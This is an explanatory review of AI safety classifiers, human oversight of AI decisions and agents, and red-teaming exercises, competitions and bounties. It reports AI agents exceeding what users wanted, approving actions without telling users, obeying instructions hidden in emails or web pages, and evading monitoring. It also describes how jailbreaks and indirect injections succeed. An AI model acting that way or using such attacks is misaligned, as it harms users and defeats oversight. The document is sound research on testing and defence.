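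### Open safety models compared

Many companies can't build their own classifiers and use safety models that anyone can download. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested fourteen of them on 79,331 prompts covering eight kinds of harm, including violence, self-harm, threats and profanity. Recall ranged from 84% to 16%. Seven of the fourteen show the spread:

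| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard (4 billion parameters) | 84.0% | 68.8% |
| Nemotron Safety (8 billion) | 77.3% | 74.9% |
| Granite Guardian (8 billion) | 68.8% | 76.8% |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion) | 45.5% | 82.2% |
| Llama Guard (12 billion) | 33.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard (20 billion) | 24.9% | 80.7% |
| MetaHateBERT (110 million) | 15.8% | 65.4% |

Sharma and colleagues varied size within one family of models while holding the training data fixed, and found that larger classifiers caught more. Harsh and colleagues found no significant relationship between size and recall across fourteen models, and conclude that larger models are no safer. But their comparison can't really settle the question, because the models came from different developers and had different rules and training data.

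The ranking also depended on how one label was counted. Qwen Guard labels prompts safe, unsafe or controversial, and Harsh and colleagues counted controversial as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the model's recall would have fallen to 47%, its precision would have risen to 89%, and it would have ranked tenth.

The labels are a bigger problem, because much of the benchmark measures how far a model agrees with an older automated tool about toxicity. All of the safe prompts and nearly three quarters of the unsafe ones come from a collection of web text that this tool had scored. Harsh and colleagues called a prompt unsafe if its score was above 0.5. Their figures for other cut-offs imply that about four fifths of the "safe" prompts scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so most were borderline. This may explain why Qwen Guard flagged 46% of the safe prompts.

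That makes the lowest recall figures less alarming, but they are still a concern. GPT-OSS Safeguard caught only 9% of profanity, which many companies would be happy to allow, but it also caught just 37% of violent prompts.

Other tests have also found large gaps. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3, an earlier version than the one in the table, missed 34.5%. *PolyGuard* tested 19 models in fields such as finance and law, and the performance of many varied widely between risk categories. Young (2025) tested ten models on 1,445 prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, and the best was right 85.3% of the time. That average combines results on new attacks with results on prompts from public benchmarks, which may have been in a model's training data.

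Developers report better results for newer models. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports an F1 score of about 89% for its own model on both requests and replies. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only when both are high. Dedicated safety models, including GPT-OSS Safeguard, scored more than ten points lower and used two to three times as much compute. But the developers ran this comparison under Iris's own safety policy, which may have favoured Iris. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that the field has no common standard for evaluating these models, so buyers can't compare published scores directly.

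### Less-used languages

Harsh and colleagues tested only English. They mention RabakBench, a set of localised safety tests that Chua and colleagues built in 2025 for languages with little training data. Local tests are needed because translating an English threat can preserve its literal meaning but can't supply the slang, slurs and allusions that people use in Malay or Albanian. For the same reason, the translated training examples in Sharma and colleagues' system may help more with formal text than with everyday speech.

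Measuring general language ability is not a substitute for such tests. OpenAI found that its gpt-oss-safeguard models did as well as the models they were built from on exam questions in 14 languages. This suggests that safety training did not damage their command of those languages, but it doesn't show their recall or false positive rate for harmful content in any of them. Lower recall in some languages would matter most in the first stage of a cascade, because the second stage cannot catch what the first stage misses.

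### Why some harms are harder to flag

Automated flagging is unusually well suited to detecting dangerous weapons information. Experts can list the restricted materials and procedures, a dangerous answer usually contains recognisable technical detail, and the evidence often appears in a single exchange. Relatively few people need the forbidden answers for legitimate work, so a company can tolerate wrongly refusing some borderline requests.

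Automated flagging may miss a person in distress even when it recognises the topic of self-harm well. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, suicide and self-harm had the highest average recall of the eight categories, at 78%, and threats the lowest, at 43%. The self-harm prompts came from a dataset of individual requests that people had labelled as harmful. Someone in a crisis may never make such a request. They may mention sleeping badly one week and giving away a pet the next, and neither message would look alarming on its own.

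Models can miss harmful content that contains no obvious keywords, even in a single sentence. *Safety-Flag* includes a statement that public schools should exclude disabled children. It contains no slur, and one of the three models shown did not flag it. Harsh and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard relies on keywords because it missed 83% of what they class as implicit harm and only 19% of explicit harm. But it also missed 88% of profanity, where the keywords are obvious, so its rules may simply be more permissive.

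Manipulation is even harder to define by its wording. "You can trust me more than your family" might be a line in a play or part of a months-long effort to isolate someone. To tell them apart, a classifier would need the history of the relationship and perhaps some knowledge of its effect on the user. The chatbot's behavior may also change over time. The January 2026 newsletter describes research in which models drifted from their usual assistant character during emotionally charged conversations, and this drift coincided with more harmful replies.

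The experiments above provide little evidence about harm spread over many chats. Harsh and colleagues scored single prompts without replies, and Cunningham and colleagues scored exchanges, which they cut to 20,000 tokens when comparing probes with classifiers. To detect a pattern over several weeks, a company would have to link conversations, which would reduce users' privacy. Even when a flag is correct, the company still has to decide what to do. Stopping the reply is sensible for a weapons request, but it could leave a suicidal user with nobody to talk to.

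### From the laboratory to live traffic

Laboratory accuracy is arguably a poor guide to performance in real use. More than half of the prompts in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark were harmful, so its precision figures don't apply to live traffic, where harm is probably much rarer. Most live requests are also clearly harmless, so a model that flags 46% of borderline web text would presumably flag far fewer recipes and spreadsheets. The benchmark's false positive rate therefore doesn't reliably predict the live rate and may well overstate it.

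Classifiers can also fail when the rules change. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied two AI safety models to real posts under the rules of the social network Bluesky. Neither outperformed general-purpose models. The one trained on a fixed set of categories adapted poorly to Bluesky's rules, while the one designed to accept new rules caught most violations but flagged too many harmless posts. A company that downloads a safety model and supplies its own policy faces a similar problem, although chatbot conversations differ from social media posts.

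Developers reply that they now test on live traffic too. Anthropic's shadow deployment directly measured a refusal rate of 0.05%. OpenAI tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. *Iris Content Guard* suggests teams adjust thresholds to the number of cases their reviewers can handle.

Anthropic has also reported results from a method in use since June 2026, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). A short instruction is added after each of Claude's replies, telling it to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged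 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

The developers' reply is convincing on false alarms and cost, but much less so on recall. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so harmful conversations that both miss do not lower it. Shared misses are a real risk because a user who has talked Claude into a harmful answer may also have persuaded it not to report that answer. However, Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This is a practical benefit, and it is also direct evidence that Anthropic's earlier methods had missed serious cases in live use.

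For agents, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The institute's earlier *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might weaken.

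## Experiments on human review and approval

Some people review flagged content, others approve an agent's actions, and professionals in fields such as medicine decide whether to override a system's conclusions. Many of the experiments are about overriding, but reviewers and approvers face some of the same problems.

### What a person adds on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

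The researchers put 370 results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Much depended on who was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team that Vaccaro and colleagues cite found both patterns using the same experimental design:

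| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A possible explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The kind of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations lost performance on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They gained on creation tasks, such as writing or making images, but the gain was not statistically significant (g = 0.19). Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

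These results weaken the case for human review and approval, because both are decision tasks and people will add less as classifiers improve. However, the experiments measured average performance, and a company might accept a slightly lower average to have a person catch a rare, severe error. It also may not know in advance whether its reviewers are better than its classifier.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the minority of experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, but this is a correlation that other differences between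 the studies may explain. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some extraction errors may remain.

### Two results from mammography

Automation bias is easiest to measure when experimenters control the AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

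| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment on brain scans, in which false alarms from an AI strongly swayed inexperienced readers but did not sway very experienced ones. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it.

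A missing flag can mislead people as well. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median recall was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Training may not prevent such errors. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received faulty advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

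The Swedish MASAI trial had a much better result. Its researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the image. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

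The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a screening that found nothing. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported the final results, and an earlier analysis covered detection and workload:

| Measure | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
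| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

In a trial of AI-supported breast cancer screening, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* emphasises that interval cancers fell by 12%, from 93 to 82. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial does show that interval cancers did not rise by more than the 20% margin the researchers set in advance. It did not measure overdiagnosis (detecting cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

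### Why the mammography results differ

Dratsch and colleagues measured how wrong AI advice affects readers, while MASAI measured the average result of using a real system in routine screening. If wrong advice cuts inexperienced readers' accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8%, their average accuracy is about 62% when 30% of the advice is wrong, as in the experiment. It would be about 79% if 2% were wrong. This assumes readers would rely on the AI equally in both cases, but they might well become less careful with a more reliable one.

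MASAI doesn't contradict the meta-analysis, because it compared radiologists with and without AI, and AI usually helps in that comparison. It did not test the AI alone.

Several design features may have helped in MASAI. The software pointed radiologists to a place on the image, which they could check by looking. The software in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment gave them a conclusion, which takes about as much work to check as to reach. MASAI's software scores also determined which mammograms a second radiologist would read, and second radiologists were scarce. A person still read every mammogram, including those with low scores.

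Sánchez favours the explanation based on ease of checking, but presents it as a hypothesis. A trial in which fifty physicians worked through complex written cases is consistent with it. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians apparently could not tell when the model's conclusions were better than their own.

Another option is to keep the person's judgement independent of the AI. In the ScreenTrustCAD screening study, two radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score could send a case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

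No experiment has varied these features one at a time in the same screening programme, so their separate effects are unknown. In November 2026, England began a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

AI support may also weaken the skills that an overseer needs. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies (bowel examinations). In procedures without AI, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so differences between the patients in each period could also explain the drop.

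### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve requests without considering them carefully, because most commands are harmless. If one in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they do consider some requests carefully. But they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they think it is unsafe.

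New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site that reported on Anthropic's data. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of work steps to 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. Intervening afterward works for mistakes that users can notice and reverse, but it is less useful if an agent has already deleted a database.

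Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks, and at one point in each session replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. A classifier that Anthropic built to replace manual approval blocked 89% of the same commands. The published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
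|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Adding the tester would therefore have raised the classifier's recall by only 0.6 percentage points. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

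Testers also became less attentive during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change.

The experiment is large and directly measures recall, but Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not protecting their own files, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose work is at stake. Among flagged real sessions, Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode and may have done different kinds of work in each.

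The classifier did worse on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. Some of those cases were in the test because an employee had rejected the action, so attentive people catch some dangerous actions. Anthropic made the classifier the default for many users in August 2026, but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

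An AI agent may act without human approval even when it is set to require it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents. When Claude was set to "Needs approval", an AI reviewer sometimes approved actions, including creating an email draft, without telling the user. In ChatGPT's agent mode, users could not set permissions for the remote browser.

### Supervising an agent's work

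Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that besides approving individual commands, developers set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. To save effort, some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well that shortcut works. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each, and an agent wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it failed automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

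Participants easily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign that a check worked, and time spent may be a better one.

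Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people respectively. Frequent use of AI agents made no clear difference. The difference by skill fits the meta-analysis, in which people added more when they were good at the task themselves.

Better displays have not solved the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising an agent that browses the web. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and got a wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error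 they were more confident that the agent was right. Each study had only twelve participants, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

Supervision can still help with some risks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web page designs in 14 of 16 tasks. However, they concentrated on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

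Closer supervision also takes up time that people use agents to save. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

### Judging flagged content

None of these experiments tested moderators on flagged chatbot conversations, so applying them to content review takes some inference. Whether a message is a real threat is also harder to establish than whether a patient has cancer. Researchers therefore often measure whether reviewers agree with each other, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

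kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each confirm 10% of flagged conversations. By chance alone, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 90% of the time, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.44. A company that reports 90% agreement may have reviewers who often disagree about which cases are harmful. Even researchers with a shared codebook disagree. Two members of Dissanayake and colleagues' team independently categorised a sample of participants' messages and test code and agreed on 75%, with a kappa of 0.63.

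High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, especially if reviewers see the same classifier score or each other's verdicts. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from a human expert or an AI. A senior reviewer who sees a junior colleague's conclusion first may therefore give it too much weight.

A second, independent review would catch more harmful conversations. In the earlier arithmetic example, one reviewer dismissed 19 of the 95 harmful conversations that the classifier had flagged. If a second reviewer with the same error rates independently judged every case, and the company acted when either reviewer confirmed the flag, both would dismiss only about 4. Wrongly confirmed conversations would rise from about 50 to 98, and review time would double. Following MASAI, a company could reserve the second review for the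 highest-scoring cases and have the classifier highlight the worrying passage instead of showing a verdict. Highlighting would probably work better for an explicit threat than for a pattern of distress across many messages, where no single passage is enough to check the flag.

Workload could matter as much as design. If moderators' attention declined as the Claude Code testers' did, they would miss more cases late in a shift. Flagged queues contain a larger share of harmful cases than ordinary permission requests do, which may help keep reviewers alert. But moderators also read distressing material for hours, and none of these experiments measured how that affects their health or decisions.

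A company can test its reviewers by planting known harmful cases in their queue, as Anthropic did with commands. Planted cases may also make reviewers briefly more attentive. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group included only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

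### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Many policies allow a government agency to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees its decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for mistakes by blaming the person who was supposed to catch them.

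The agent experiments support Green's claim about reviewers' ability. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the usual lists of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that AI models tend to agree with users and that people trust models that agree with them more, which could make overseers less sceptical.

Even a careful overseer cannot see some failures. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors could not have calculated those rates because they saw one patient at a time. Moderators who see only flagged conversations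 have the same problem.

The main reply to Green is that oversight can be designed and tested like any other safeguard. MASAI is strong evidence for this. Its researchers specified who would read which images and what the software would show, then followed the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. Similarly, an experiment found that a permission prompt caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which gave Anthropic a reason to replace it.

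Green's proposal would allow human oversight that has been tested. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof, which Green places on the agency. By the same standard, an AI company would have to publish the share of planted cases its reviewers catch before citing human review as a reason to consider a product safe.

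## Adversarial testing: exercises, competitions and bounties

Planted cases only cover harms that someone has already thought of, so companies also use red teams. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which by the 1960s used it for people who modelled Soviet behaviour.

### How a test runs

Organisers start with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can do. A novice looking for help with a biological weapon is a different threat from a thief who plants instructions on a web page to make someone's shopping agent overspend. The threat model helps organisers decide who should test the system, how much access and time testers need, and what counts as success. Feffer and colleagues drew up a list of questions for organisers, including whether the testers' resources match a real attacker's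 and who is responsible for fixing any flaws found.

In May 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began looking for universal jailbreaks that would defeat the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes, models without some of the usual guardrails, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

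An outside attacker would have none of these advantages and would probably need more time than such a team. By the end of the project, testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and they set off many moderation flags while developing their attacks. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would eventually have lost their account.

Someone also has to decide whether an attack worked, which is hard when acceptable use depends on context. Security professionals break into systems with the owner's permission, and Anthropic says this work differs from an attack in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A grader who sees only the text can't tell which it is. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk. The same prompt might therefore succeed from one account and fail from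 another, so testers need to record which kind they used.

### Who does the testing

Expert teams can spend longer on a problem and combine different skills. In 2025, specialists at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker. By combining them with an attack on the AI itself, the team could take control of the computers the agent had access to and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI reports that the combined attack worked about half the time. A conventional security test or a list of hostile prompts would probably have missed it.

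Automated attackers are models or search programs that write and revise prompts. They cost less per attempt and can run again after every update. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* used them to generate hundreds of thousands of attempts, covering 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

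*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) argues that red-teaming prompts have to suit the product. A banking chatbot that refuses every question about explosives could still reveal a customer's balance.

Public competitions and bounties bring in people a company would not have thought to hire. A competition ranks participants over a fixed period, while a bounty pays for each discovery that qualifies. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a bounty for safety problems, including risks from agents, according to FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI Launches First AI Safety Bug Bounty Program Targeting Model Abuse*. Both formats reward success, so participants have a reason to focus on the problems that look easiest to find.

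### The 2025 agent competition

For a month in March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents built on 22 leading models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes 44 simulated settings, each with tools and rules for the agent. In one, a shopping agent had information that its user was 14 and was supposed to refuse to buy a gun. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes without knowing which model they were attacking. AI judges gave quick verdicts, and experts from the British and American government institutes ruled on appeals.

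Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The average success rate per session was 12.7%. The success rate by target was 100%, because participants got every model to break its rules on every type of behaviour they tested. A company could accurately quote whichever of these three rates suited it.

Success also depended on whether the attack was direct, where the attacker talks to the agent, or indirect, where the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

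| What the agent did wrong | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopted a forbidden goal | 7.0% | – |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

For prohibited actions, indirect attacks succeeded almost nine times as often as direct ones. They also weaken other safeguards, because a user who never sees the hidden instruction can't report it and may approve the resulting action.

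Zou and colleagues then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the settings after one try, and most broke them in nearly all settings after ten. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, the result mainly shows that attacks carry over from one model to another. Attacks that beat the most robust models also tended to beat weaker ones, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses.

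Bengio and colleagues gave a lower figure in their 2025 update, about half within ten tries. They used developers' reported results for major models released since April 2024 and noted a slight decline over time. The update covers a different set of models, including some newer ones, so the gap between "about half" and "nearly all" is not a clean measure of progress.

OpenAI reports that in its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got past the model's training fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement. These are rates per request, so they aren't comparable with "about half within ten tries". If each request were an independent try, an 8.5% chance of success would grow to about 59% over ten tries, though this estimate leaves out the classifiers and account bans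 used alongside the deployed model.

### How long experts need

Testers can also measure a safeguard by how long it takes to break, which is arguably a better measure when every system eventually fails. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The time it took to find a jailbreak varied enormously. *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI published that month, compares the times for two leading systems released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, compares the times for two kinds of harm on one model. The Decoder reported AISI's result for GPT-5.5 in 2026.

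| System | Kind of misuse | Time to find a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier leading system | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Leading system released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| One model | Biological | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The time required rose roughly fortyfold, from ten minutes to seven hours, but much of that gain may have come from closing off known attacks. In the ten-minute test, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, whereas the later system required a new attack. Closing off known attacks is still valuable because people without expertise mostly depend on copying them, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop something similar. However, the seven hours measures only how long the first discovery took. If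 the discoverer publishes the attack, everyone else may again need only ten minutes until the company repairs the fault.

Each figure also describes one team's search, and another team might have been luckier or slower. The difference between seven hours on one system and six on another is not evidence that safeguards got worse, particularly because the tests covered different harms.

The table's third and fourth rows are probably the most useful to a customer. The same model withstood expert attacks for five hours on biological weapons but ten minutes on other subjects, so a good result for biology is almost no evidence of how well a model is protected against fraud or harassment. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which harms it directs that effort at. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and capability accounted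 for only about 10% of the variation in robustness across the models in the Gray Swan competition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were especially hard to defend because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair a copy on someone else's computer.

### Biology bounties and the Fable 5 dispute

In April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer all five questions in a biological safety test, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) lists the terms. Applicants needed experience in red teaming, security or biosecurity, testing ran until late July, and partial success could earn a smaller award. The offer covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If nobody won the prize, one could therefore conclude little about ChatGPT on the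 web, where the surrounding safeguards may differ.

After the bounties on its weapons classifiers, Anthropic ran another before releasing Claude Fable 5, and more than 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak, according to XOOMAR on the developer site DEV Community. Three days after the model's release on 9 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on it, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

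The bounty result is consistent with the Amazon report because it concerned universal jailbreaks, while Amazon had found a narrow one. Anthropic and the government seem to have differed on how much a narrow jailbreak matters. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution. Comparison with other models is a reasonable test of severity, but Anthropic was judging its own product while its access to the market was at stake.

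Developers and researchers can disagree even about whether a jailbreak occurred. When another researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the examples and that the rest contained only public information, Eduard Kovacs reported for the news site SecurityWeek.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun work on a common severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4. The draft adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs, and how easy it is to find. Reviewers can raise the resulting level but not lower it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw then would have scored high, but it would score zero today because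 every scanner detects Log4Shell. A company using this scale would have to re-score its old findings as other tools improve, and some scores would fall even if the company had fixed nothing.

### What a failed attack shows

One failed attack shows only that one input did not work on one occasion against one configuration of the system. Many failed attacks by capable people are better evidence, mainly of how much effort a successful attack takes. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, then by the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a discovery is compatible with a rate of up to one per 333 hours. At that rate, the public would find about thirty in 10,000 hours of similar work after launch.

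Hours of testing are only a rough guide, because testers differ in skill. Half an hour from someone who has broken ten similar systems may be worth more than a week from a beginner. Bounty hunters may also stop when the prize no longer seems worth the effort, while a criminal group expecting a larger reward would continue. A test that finds no failures may not apply to a later version of the product, or to real use if the model recognised that it was being tested.

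A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but not that it is dangerous. AISI cautions that its tests measure whether a model complies with forbidden requests, not whether a novice could use the answers.

### Is red teaming theatre?

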